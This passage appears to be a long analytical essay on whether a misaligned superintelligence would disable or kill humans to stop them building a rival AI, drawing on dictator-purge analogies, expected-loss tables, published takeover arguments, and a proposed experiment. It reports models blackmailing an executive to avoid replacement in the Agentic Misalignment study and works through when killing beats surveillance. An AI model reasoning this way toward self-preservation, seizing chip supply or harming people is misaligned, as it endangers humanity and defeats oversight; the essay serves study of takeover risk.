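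The other premises parallel the dictator's reasoning. Humans' ability to build a rival corresponds to a general's ability to stage a coup. Under the premise about goodwill, the AI discounts humans' friendliness as a ruler discounts an oath. The premise about cost corresponds to the cost of a purge.

But the claim that humans would oppose the AI's goals makes the parallel less exact. A ruler who purges a loyal general doesn't know whether the general will ever turn on him. A misaligned AI could be fairly confident that people would want to replace it once they understood it. If so, it would be acting against people because of their probable intentions as well as their capability.

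The argument also works if nobody is hostile. A company might train a new system because its customers want a better one, without considering the existing superintelligence at all. For humans, the intention term in Singer's formula becomes the chance that they build another superintelligence for any reason, which could be high among people who build AI for a living. The closest parallel is Song Taizu, who is said to have trusted his generals but feared what their soldiers might make them do. An AI could likewise trust a team of engineers completely and still fear the goals of their next system. The AI's own existence would show that engineers can build a superintelligence with goals they never intended.

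So even a sincere human promise would be worth little to the AI. People might change their minds, or they might keep their promise not to attack the AI but create a rival by mistake.

### Rivals, resources and shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They discuss rivals most fully in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the book's online supplement. It lists aims that would help an AI achieve almost any goal, including surviving, gaining resources, improving its technology and, as a separate item, preventing competitors. They write that another superintelligence might force the AI to share the universe's resources, or might even destroy the AI.

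They also distinguish how the AI would avoid shutdown from how it would avoid competition. To avoid shutdown, it hides its activities and copies of itself, builds its own factories and makes sure humans can't attack them with nuclear weapons. To avoid competition, it stops other projects, and its own developer, from creating powerful AIs. It then either permanently removes humanity's ability to create competitors or becomes so strong that no later superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it. They add that such security may be impossible if defending against some attacks always uses up resources.

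| Motive | What humans have that matters to the AI | What would remove the motive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resources | Land, energy and matter | The AI has no use for what humans have |
| Shutdown | The means to switch it off or alter it | The AI is out of humans' reach |
| Rivals | The ability to build another superintelligence | Humans lose that ability, or no rival could do harm |

These motives can lead to the same attack, but an AI could have one without the others. Suppose an AI had copies of itself on several planets and drew its energy from places humans didn't use. Humans couldn't shut it down and would have nothing it wanted, but it would still have reason to worry that their laboratories might build a rival. By contrast, a community without computers couldn't build a rival, but if it lived on top of a valuable mineral deposit, it would be in the way of an AI that wanted the mineral.

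The motives also differ in urgency. A deposit of iron will still be there in a century, but a competing laboratory may finish its system next year. Yudkowsky and Soares call preventing rivals an urgent goal because the AI doesn't control the deadline, and they think this goal might push a young AI to act prematurely.

On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to prefer plans in which other agents make few or no important decisions. Relying on human goodwill, by leaving people free to build AIs and trusting them not to, would depend on human decisions for as long as there are humans. They also expect the AI to avoid improving itself in ways that would teach people how to build competitors, so it would be limiting human capability well before any open conflict.

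Soares also makes the rival argument when explaining why an AI indifferent to humans would kill them. His main reason is resources. Living things contain usable energy, and an AI that captured the sun's output would freeze the Earth even if it never touched anyone. He adds that humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a problem for the first even if humans alone stood no chance against it. He thinks it would probably be easier for the AI to take humans apart than to make everything it builds robust against whatever they create next. He considers this an extra reason, since he thinks resources would be enough.

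In Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. It would prefer a world without humans for two reasons, neither of which involves a rival: humans might switch it off, and it could make paper clips from the atoms in their bodies.

A passage from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as given in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), comes closer. According to the passage, an unfriendly superintelligence "would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences". "Replacing" could mean switching the AI off and installing another, in which case its motive is to avoid shutdown. It could also mean building a rival system strong enough to push the AI aside.

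Bostrom has also explained why an AI would care about being first. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage and shape the future as it liked, while a latecomer might find that competitors had already taken everything within reach. But he makes these points to explain why an AI would want more intelligence and resources, and does not conclude that it would attack possible makers of a rival. He also cautions that an AI unsure whether other powerful AIs exist would face strategic complications that nobody fully understands.

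The rival motive seems to be a minor part of the public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, found 14 versions of the argument that a misaligned superintelligence would eliminate humanity, from 12 speakers. In its summary of that argument, the AI develops aims such as self-preservation and resource acquisition and ends up competing with humanity itself. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) also attributes the danger to the AI's strange goals, indifference and use of resources, without mentioning rivals. Refuting the rival argument would therefore leave most of the case for extinction unanswered. Someone who thinks an AI could find all the resources it wants in space would still need to answer the rival argument.

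### How far ahead the AI would have to be

The premise that a rival would be dangerous is in tension with the premise that humans would be easy to disable. An AI only slightly stronger than humanity would have a lot to fear from a rival, but attacking humans would be risky. If it were far stronger, it could disable everyone easily but might also be able to defeat anything they built. The argument fits best when the AI is strong enough to beat humans but not every rival they might make.

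The purge rule helps show how wide that middle range is. Suppose everything the AI hopes to control is worth 100, and humans have a 10 percent chance of building a rival that would take half of it. The AI then expects to lose 5 if it leaves humans alone. If disabling them would use up 1 and carry a 1 percent chance of losing everything, the AI expects to lose only about 2 that way, so it disables them.

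If the AI is so far ahead that the chance of a rival taking half is only one in a thousand, the expected loss falls to 0.05. But with a larger lead, disabling humans probably takes fewer resources too, and if it takes only 0.01, the AI still does it. A large lead protects humans only if the danger they pose shrinks faster than the resources needed to disable them. The same condition applied to a ruler deciding whether to purge his general.

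The opposite case is an AI that might lose. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI which could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity is less dangerous than the usual analysis of very powerful AIs suggests. It is less likely to win a conflict, and so has less motive to start one. On his account, the AI's choice depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperating compared with attacking, allowing for the chance that an attack fails. In the example, an attack with a 20 percent chance of losing everything carries an expected loss of about 21, while the danger from a rival is only 5, so the AI would leave humans alone.

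Shulman suggests building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperation and what it could seize. This should weaken an AI's motive to take human resources more reliably than its motive to stop humans from making a rival. A rival might leave an AI with modest demands the few resources it needs, but it might also switch it off. When Noema asked Bostrom about an AI limited to making 100 paper clips a day for ten days, he replied that it would then try to maximise the probability of making exactly the right number. Such an AI would still have a reason to prevent even a small chance of interference.

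Waiting can be risky too. Suppose an attack today has a 20 percent chance of losing the AI everything, but in three years the chance will be only 1 percent. If humans have a 10 percent chance each year of building a rival that would take half of what the AI has, its expected loss is about 14 percent if it waits and 20 percent if it attacks now, so it waits. If the chance of a rival is 20 percent a year, the expected loss from waiting rises to about 25 percent and the AI attacks now, which is the premature action that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The AI's decision changes only because people are progressing faster toward a rival, even though nobody has become more hostile to it.

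*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that disabling humans is always the AI's best choice. It models a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence that can either trade with humans or steal from them. The AI cooperates when humans can credibly punish it. Even when humans are too weak to do this, they can make theft unprofitable by threatening to produce only enough to live on, and a patient AI then pays in advance for goods it would otherwise have stolen. Humanity does badly when several disadvantages combine, such as having no credible way to punish the AI and no means of exit.

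Threatening to stop working is a better defense against a thief than against an AI afraid of rivals, because idle people produce nothing worth stealing but some of them can still build an AI. Their work would protect them only if its value to the AI outweighed the danger they posed. *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page of the supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, claims that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. If that is right, humans lack the protection that commanders may have under a dictator who needs them.

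Humans could use their ability to build a rival as a sanction. A credible threat to build one if the AI attacked would give them bargaining power, much as a general's army can keep him in his post. But that ability is also why the AI would want to disable them. The threat could deter an attack only if humans could still carry it out after the attack had begun, for example because they had people and equipment the AI couldn't find. If a surprise attack would destroy the ability completely, having it only gives the AI a reason to attack.

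### Other sources of rivals

A superintelligence might be more likely than humans to create its own rival. It would be much better than they are at designing AIs, and if it built an improved version of itself with slightly different goals, that version could compete with it. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this. They expect the AI to want better versions of itself, but only as far as it can keep them aligned with its preferences.

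This weakens the argument less than it might seem to. An AI that can reliably pass on its goals to its successors has solved its own version of the problem, but humans could still create a rival. If it can't, its successors are a greater danger to it than humans are, but it still has reason to remove the lesser danger if it can do so easily. It might also avoid developing some technologies. Bostrom suggests that a single dominant AI might do this if it were unsure of its own stability, as a world government might avoid technologies that would help rebels.

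The argument also tends to assume that there is only one superintelligence. If several already exist, each would still have competitors after disabling humans. In a footnote to *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the reasoning applies to a coalition too, because AIs that had agreed to divide the available resources among themselves would not want to share them with a newcomer.

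In Acemoglu and his co-authors' model of coalitions, though, members also gain by throwing out partners, so the AIs might turn on each other as well as on possible newcomers. Their agreement would last only if the coalition was stable in the model's sense, or if the AIs could commit to it in some way that dictators' allies can't. An AI busy watching its partners might have less attention to spare for humans, or it might move faster to stop them from building another AI.

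### Building a rival or becoming one

Humans might produce a rival without building an AI in the ordinary sense, by becoming superintelligent themselves. According to Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Bostrom sees machine AI and whole brain emulation as the two main paths to superintelligence. An emulation would be a copy of a particular person's brain, accurate down to the connections between cells, that runs on a computer and keeps the person's memory and personality. The article also mentions that living brains might be connected directly to large amounts of computing power.

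Dictatorships have a similar distinction between kingmakers, who help someone else gain or keep power, and pretenders, who could claim it themselves. Zhukov was a kingmaker for Khrushchev in 1957, whereas a ruler's brother may have his own claim to the throne. Someone who builds a rival AI is like a kingmaker, and may have no more control over the rival than Zhukov had over Khrushchev, while a person who becomes superintelligent is like a pretender.

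The texts by Yudkowsky, Soares, Shulman and Bostrom discussed here do not argue that an AI would disable people who might themselves become rivals. Bostrom describes emulation as a route to superintelligence, which is a different claim. Yudkowsky and Soares write about humans *creating* competing AIs, though their wording is sometimes broader. For example, they say the AI would prefer to share the future with as few other superintelligences as possible, and an emulated human could be one of those. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they warn against giving an AI free rein to kill its neighbours or to prevent any from ever existing. An enhanced human would be such a neighbour, but they don't discuss that case.

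The argument extends fairly easily to enhanced or emulated humans, because an AI that fears competition has no obvious reason to care whether a competitor began as a program or a person. But the danger would probably develop differently. A laboratory that has already built one superintelligence may need only money, chips and time to build another, whereas enhancing or emulating a human mind to the same level would take technology that doesn't exist, and the AI could probably block that technology long before it worked.

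An AI could also infer more about an emulation's goals than about those of a future machine built by engineers. The engineers may fail to give the machine the goals they want, so the AI can't infer much about its goals from theirs. An emulation would at least start with the values of the person it copied. The AI could therefore tell a friendly candidate from a hostile one, though it would still have to allow for how the person might change after a large increase in power.

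An AI could stop people from building a rival by controlling the limited stock of advanced chips and the factories that make them. If it also feared that people might become rivals themselves, it would have to control medicine and brain science, or monitor their use indefinitely. The possibility of people becoming rivals therefore adds little to the argument in the short term, but it could make the AI's fear of humans last longer.

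### Whether present models act on capability

No existing experiment can show what a superintelligence would do. Experiments can test whether current models treat people differently depending on how much power those people have over them, but the published ones have mostly varied people's plans instead.

The most relevant study is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several AI companies in fictional businesses. In the best-known scenario, a model with a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry, handles a company's email. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model that afternoon. When the company's new direction also conflicted with the model's goal, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

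Lynch and colleagues then tested the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately. In some versions the company shared the model's goal and planned to replace it with a new model that would pursue the same goal. In others the goals conflicted, but nobody planned to replace the model. Either condition was enough to make some models blackmail someone or leak confidential documents. Learning that the replacement shared their goal made many models less likely to blackmail the executive, but it did not always stop them. The models behaved well when there was no conflict of goals and no plan to replace or restrict them.

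The models behaved well in the versions with no plan to replace them and no conflict over goals, which is slight evidence against the idea that present models act on capability alone. A company that runs a model can replace it at any time, even if no one has announced a plan to. If that power were enough to provoke the models, they should have attacked in those versions too. They seem to have responded to what people intended, or to a difference in goals. But the models may not have thought about a power that nobody mentioned, and a superintelligence would be less likely to overlook it.

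The scenarios were also contrived, since one email gave the model a motive and another gave it blackmail material on the executive. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was being tested. The models' behaviour may depend heavily on whether they think the scenario is real or a test.

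Gomez (2025) repeated the blackmail scenario with ten models in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*. Without countermeasures, the models blackmailed the executive in about 39 percent of runs. The rate fell to about 1 percent when they could report their concerns to a channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. This makes the models look less like rulers removing a dangerous man and more like employees who behave better when they have somewhere to take a grievance. But the channel did more than give the model another option, because the pause also limited the executive's capability to replace it immediately.

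Games between models may test more directly whether they remove the strong, but the rules can give them a reason to do so. In the Elimination Game, a benchmark by Lech Mazur, language models talk in public and in private and vote out one player each round. The eliminated players then choose a winner from the last two. This gives a model good reason to vote against a skilful or popular player, who is more likely to beat it in the final. Since all the players are competing to win, a vote against the strongest is like A's shot at C when the three duellists fire in random order. It shows that the model can recognise a dangerous opponent, but not whether it would treat a person that way when nobody had told it to compete.

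For the war game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in a crisis. On each turn, a model announces what it intends to do and then chooses an action, which may be different. Its opponent therefore has to weigh these announcements against the model's record and weapons. A ruler has a similar problem with oaths, and the game can show whether models discount promises. It can't isolate the effect of strength, because each side's apparent intentions and other factors also change during play.

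A clean test would vary a person's power to replace the model and hold that person's intentions fixed. None of these experiments does this, and no published study appears to have done it. The email scenario would be easy to adapt:

| | The executive is content with the model | The executive wants to replace it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can replace it alone | A | B |
| Has no say over it | C | D |

The capability rule predicts more harmful acts in A than in C, although the executive is equally friendly in both. If the models responded only to intention, A would have as many harmful acts as C, and B as many as D. If they multiplied capability by intention, as in Singer's formula, power would matter more when the executive was hostile, so B and D would differ more than A and C.

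The embarrassing information would have to be equally damaging and the executive equally senior in every version. Otherwise the model might act against the more powerful person because blackmailing him would achieve more. Another version could give the executive sole control over something irrelevant to the model, such as the office lease, to check that the model was reacting to his power over the model itself and not to power in general.

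Telling the model that the executive is content might not hold its estimate of his intentions fixed, because it might assume that anyone with the power to replace it would eventually use it. The researchers could ask the model, in separate runs, how likely the executive would be to replace it in the next year if he could, and compare runs in which the answers were similar. To test the rival argument specifically, they could also vary whether the executive could only switch the model off or could also train a competitor with different goals.

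Such a test would be far easier than the archive study of purged officers. Distinguishing a 5 percent rate of harmful acts from a 10 percent rate would take about 1,700 runs across the four versions in the table. A researcher can run the same model through the scenario that many times, changing one fact about the executive at a time.

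## Which humans a capability test would reach, and whether it calls for killing

An AI that judged people only by whether they could build a rival would have little reason to target most of them first. A nurse or a farmer can't build a superintelligence, and neither can an AI researcher without many advanced chips. The ability depends on chip factories, data centres, stored models and a few specialists, and an AI could take most of it away without killing anyone. Whether it would stop there depends on how quickly other people could rebuild what it took and how well it could watch them.

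### Where the capability lies

Chip manufacture is the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the circuits of the most advanced chips. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced processors, largely in Taiwan. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. An AI that seized or disabled perhaps a few dozen sites could stop the supply of new advanced chips for years.

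That would leave the chips already in use. The largest data centres are easy to find because they can draw hundreds of megawatts, but universities, offices and homes hold many smaller collections of chips. Whether those matter depends on how much computing power it would take to build a rival, which nobody knows. If researchers found a much more efficient way to build one, the AI would have to search much smaller buildings.

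Stored models are harder to remove. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive. People all over the world have downloaded openly published models, so the AI could never be sure it had deleted every copy. But a stored model does nothing until somebody runs it on suitable chips.

There is no reliable count of the people who could direct the training of a leading AI model, but even a generous guess of 100,000 would be one person in 80,000. A strict capability test would rank these specialists far above everyone else. They would also be the hardest to disarm without harming them, because skill can't be taken away like an office. Still, they depend on equipment more than Han Xin did, since even a brilliant engineer can't train a large model without chips.

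An early superintelligence would run on the same chips and data centres that humans would use to build a rival, so it would have more reason to seize them than destroy them. As long as it relied on human technicians to keep the power on and replace broken parts, it would also need some of the people it had most reason to fear, much as a dictator needs his commanders.

### Why the test might extend to everyone

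How many people the test reaches depends on how far ahead the AI looks. If it considers only the next year, the threat comes from existing laboratories and their suppliers. Over ten years, today's physics students could learn the necessary skills from published papers and textbooks. Over a century, any population large enough to support advanced industry might build a rival, even if nobody alive today could. Engineers went from the first transistor in 1947 to today's AI in less than 80 years, and survivors with a good library would already know that such AI can be built.

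But a library isn't enough to make advanced chips, which also takes mines, refineries, a power grid, thousands of specialised suppliers, and enough farmers to feed everyone who works in them. A few thousand survivors on an island could preserve every textbook and still be unable to make a modern processor for many generations. Under the long-run argument, an AI therefore has reason to prevent large industrial populations outside its control, but it has reason to eliminate small communities only if it can't stop them from growing.

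People who had lost their chip factories would also need years of conspicuous construction before they threatened anybody, whereas a general could seize the palace in an hour. A superintelligence that could see the building sites could wait for evidence of an attempt to rebuild and then stop it.

An AI might also judge people's intentions better than a dictator can. It could read their messages, compare what they told different friends and watch everyone at once, without relying on a secret police chief who has ambitions of his own. But a friendly engineer might still build a dangerous rival by mistake, so the AI would also need to know what she was working on. Her work is probably easier to observe than her feelings, though people who knew they were being watched would try to hide what they were doing. Surveillance also couldn't reveal what their unborn grandchildren would want.

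### Guarding humans or killing them

A simple calculation shows how good the surveillance would have to be. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose an AI has already taken power and expects to control resources worth 100. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that some group of people starts a project that would produce a rival. Guards cost 0.01 a year and discover the project in time with probability *d*. If they miss it, the rival takes half of everything. The yearly cost of guarding humans is then

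0.01 + 0.10 × (1 − *d*) × 50.

Killing everyone brings a one-time loss of 2, which covers the effort, the risk that it goes wrong, and anything useful that humans would have provided. If the AI discounts the future at 1 percent a year, this is equivalent to losing 0.02 every year.

| Projects the guards discover | Yearly loss from missed projects | Total yearly cost of guarding | Cheaper choice |
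| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.51 | Killing |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.06 | Killing |
| 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.02 | Equal |
| 99.9% | 0.005 | 0.015 | Guarding |
| 99.99% | 0.0005 | 0.0105 | Guarding |

The answer changes at a detection rate of 99.8 percent, which is hard to achieve. But the AI would lose 5 a year if it left humans unguarded, so guards would be worth having even if they caught only one project in a hundred. The case for controlling humans is therefore much stronger than the case for killing them.

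Disarming humans lowers the detection rate the guards need. If the AI holds the chip factories, the chance that anyone starts a serious project might fall from 10 percent a year to 0.1 percent. The AI then does better by guarding than by killing, as long as the guards discover more than 80 percent of projects. The AI's own growth could have the same effect. If it became so strong that a rival could take only 0.5 from it instead of 50, a detection rate of 80 percent would be enough even without disarmament.

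Patience, by contrast, favors killing. An AI that discounted the future at only 0.01 percent a year would treat the one-time cost of killing as equivalent to 0.0002 a year, which is less than the guards' wages. It would kill everyone even if the guards never missed anything. If the guards cost almost nothing, it would spare humans only if the guards discovered more than 99.996 percent of projects, or 99.6 percent if it also held the chip factories. A superintelligence's choice therefore depends heavily on whether it would notice the cost of guarding humans forever.

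### Would an AI spare humans if it cost almost nothing?

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, expects that an AI would find it easier to kill people than to guard them. The surveillance would have to work against people trying to defeat it, and he asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" In the example, this amounts to doubting that the detection rate would be high enough to justify the guards.

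Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares should compare quantities. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by somewhere between a billionth and a trillionth. He thought sparing them would mainly delay the AI, probably by closer to a month than a year, while it expanded its industry in a way that kept the Earth habitable. He also thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion, using far less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman added that several superintelligent AI police for every person would not take many resources compared with keeping that person alive.

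If they are right, guards would use almost none of the AI's resources, and the patient AI loses one of its reasons to kill. It would still have to worry about projects the guards missed. Shulman answers that the police would be copies of the secure systems the AI used everywhere else. That is convincing for an AI that has spread across the solar system, because humans would have to get past defences built to stop much stronger opponents, but less so for an AI that has just taken power and still runs in a few captured data centres.

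When sparing humans takes so few resources, a faint preference can decide whether an AI does it. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend much more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI might care about its makers to a similar degree, or spare them because it expected other powerful beings to reward it. He acknowledges that an AI could also have a faint preference for humans to die, but he thinks nobody understands the psychology of advanced AI well enough to be confident that it wouldn't care at all.

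Soares answered that he had written about an AI that was completely indifferent to humans, and that whether an AI would be indifferent was a separate question. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But such an AI might replace humans with an improved imitation, which he wouldn't count as survival. Shulman objected that most people care a great deal about whether they and their families will be killed, so it matters whether the prediction is true. By this point they disagreed mostly about what an AI would value, and only partly about whether humans could threaten it.

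Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths at about 50 percent if an AI took over. He was most worried about war between powerful AIs, in which one that delayed a few days to protect humans might lose its share of everything. He also thought a fairly weak AI might have to kill humans to make sure they weren't a threat. The capability motive is therefore most dangerous early on, when the AI can defeat humans but can't yet contain them reliably.

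Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the same discussion, at first guessed that a takeover had a 50 percent chance of killing more than 99 percent of people, and later reduced this to about 20 percent. He gives more recent estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AIs take over, he puts the chance of human extinction at around 25 percent, and expects about 35 percent of people to die if humanity survives. On average, about half of all people would die (25 + 0.75 × 35 ≈ 51).

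Greenblatt attributes most of the risk of extinction, about 15 percentage points, to industrial expansion that makes the Earth uninhabitable. If that doesn't cause extinction, he thinks killing to take or keep power has about a 5 percent chance of doing so, and would kill about a quarter of the population on average. An AI that still considered humans a slight threat might improve its chances of staying in power by killing most people, although killing fewer could help it keep human allies. So fear of what humans could do accounts for little of the extinction risk in his estimate, but may account for many of the deaths.

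These numbers are guesses, and nobody has evidence that could settle even large disagreements about them. Greenblatt describes the work as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. A reader replied that he could not go above 10 to 15 percent, partly because if people had managed to make an AI care about humans in the right way, it probably wouldn't have taken over.

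Humans who survived might not be free. Greenblatt suggests that an AI with only a slight wish to keep humans alive might destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. People in either condition would find it very hard to build a rival, so the AI could guard against competitors and still act on its slight wish to keep humans alive.

### Giving both sides a reason not to attack

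If killing is most likely while humans can still threaten the AI, it matters whether the two sides could avoid a fight at that stage. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) examines this for moderately powerful AIs, which have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk by fighting. The paper treats humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Each side has reason to do permanent damage if it attacks, since the other could otherwise recover and retaliate.

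| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters. If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, attacking brings 1,000 instead of nothing. This is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both stayed peaceful.

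Like the argument about rivals, this one doesn't require anyone to be hostile. The law treats an AI as its developer's property, and a company whose AI shares 40 percent of the company's goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80 percent. Salib and Goldstein don't treat fear of rivals as a separate motive, but the replacement would be a rival in practice, because it would have different goals and would use the first AI's computers.

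#### Why simple promises fail

Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't deter it, because it already expects humans to shut it down. An agreement not to attack would fail for the same reason a promise between a dictator and his general does. If the AI broke the agreement and won, no court could enforce it.

A legal right not to be deleted is more promising but fragile. Salib and Goldstein model it as a transfer from humans to an AI that obeys them. The AI must get more than 1,000 for obedience to be better than rebellion, and humans must keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone. A transfer of 1,500 meets both conditions if there is 5,000 to divide, but no transfer does if there is only 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because they give something up every time they honour it.

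#### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them, as corporations already can. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. A court can enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides gain from it. In their numerical example, each side gets 3 from a completed deal and 1 without one. A surprise attack gives the attacker 2,000 more than peace does, so the prospect of more than 1,000 such deals would outweigh it if neither side discounts the future. They think the right to contract could make many billions of deals possible.

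Even with those gains, peace isn't certain. The two sides are in an assurance game, where each does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, and by attacking if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting the rights publicly would help, because it would show the AI that humans intended to cooperate.

One objection is that the AI could spend its earnings on weapons or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that the AI's chance of winning a war isn't decisive, because war also has to be worth more to it than continued trade. They suggest making the rights conditional on the AI not increasing its ability to harm humans. They would also deny it the rights to improve itself, copy itself freely and keep its activities private.

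Their reply is strongest when the sides are fairly equal. In one of their examples, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects 40 percent from fighting, so many peaceful divisions would leave both better off. But if the AI had a 99 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent, it would expect about 98 percent from fighting. Any division it accepted would then leave humans with no more than about 2 percent. Humans might be able to live on that, but it would not give them bargaining power for long.

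Trade also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that they will for longer than many people think. Even an AI that was better than humans at everything might still pay them to maintain its server farms, so that it could use its own computing power for more valuable work. Soares thinks a sufficiently capable AI would instead take humans apart and use their atoms to make a better trading partner. Salib and Goldstein concede that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to keep trading, so they disagree with him mainly about how long it would take AI to reach that point.

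The proposal deals less well with the fear of rivals, because humans who trade with an AI can still build another. The most valuable trading partners might be the people who supply computing power, and they could use the same chips to train a competitor. Salib and Goldstein worry that an AI that rapidly improves itself would upset the balance, and an AI would have the same worry about humans building a stronger successor.

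Humans and the AI could agree that neither would build a more powerful system, but no court could enforce the agreement once such a system existed, so they would have to catch a violation before then. That is at least more realistic than catching a surprise attack, because the violator would need many chips and probably months to use them, and inspectors from the other side could look for the chips and signs of their use.
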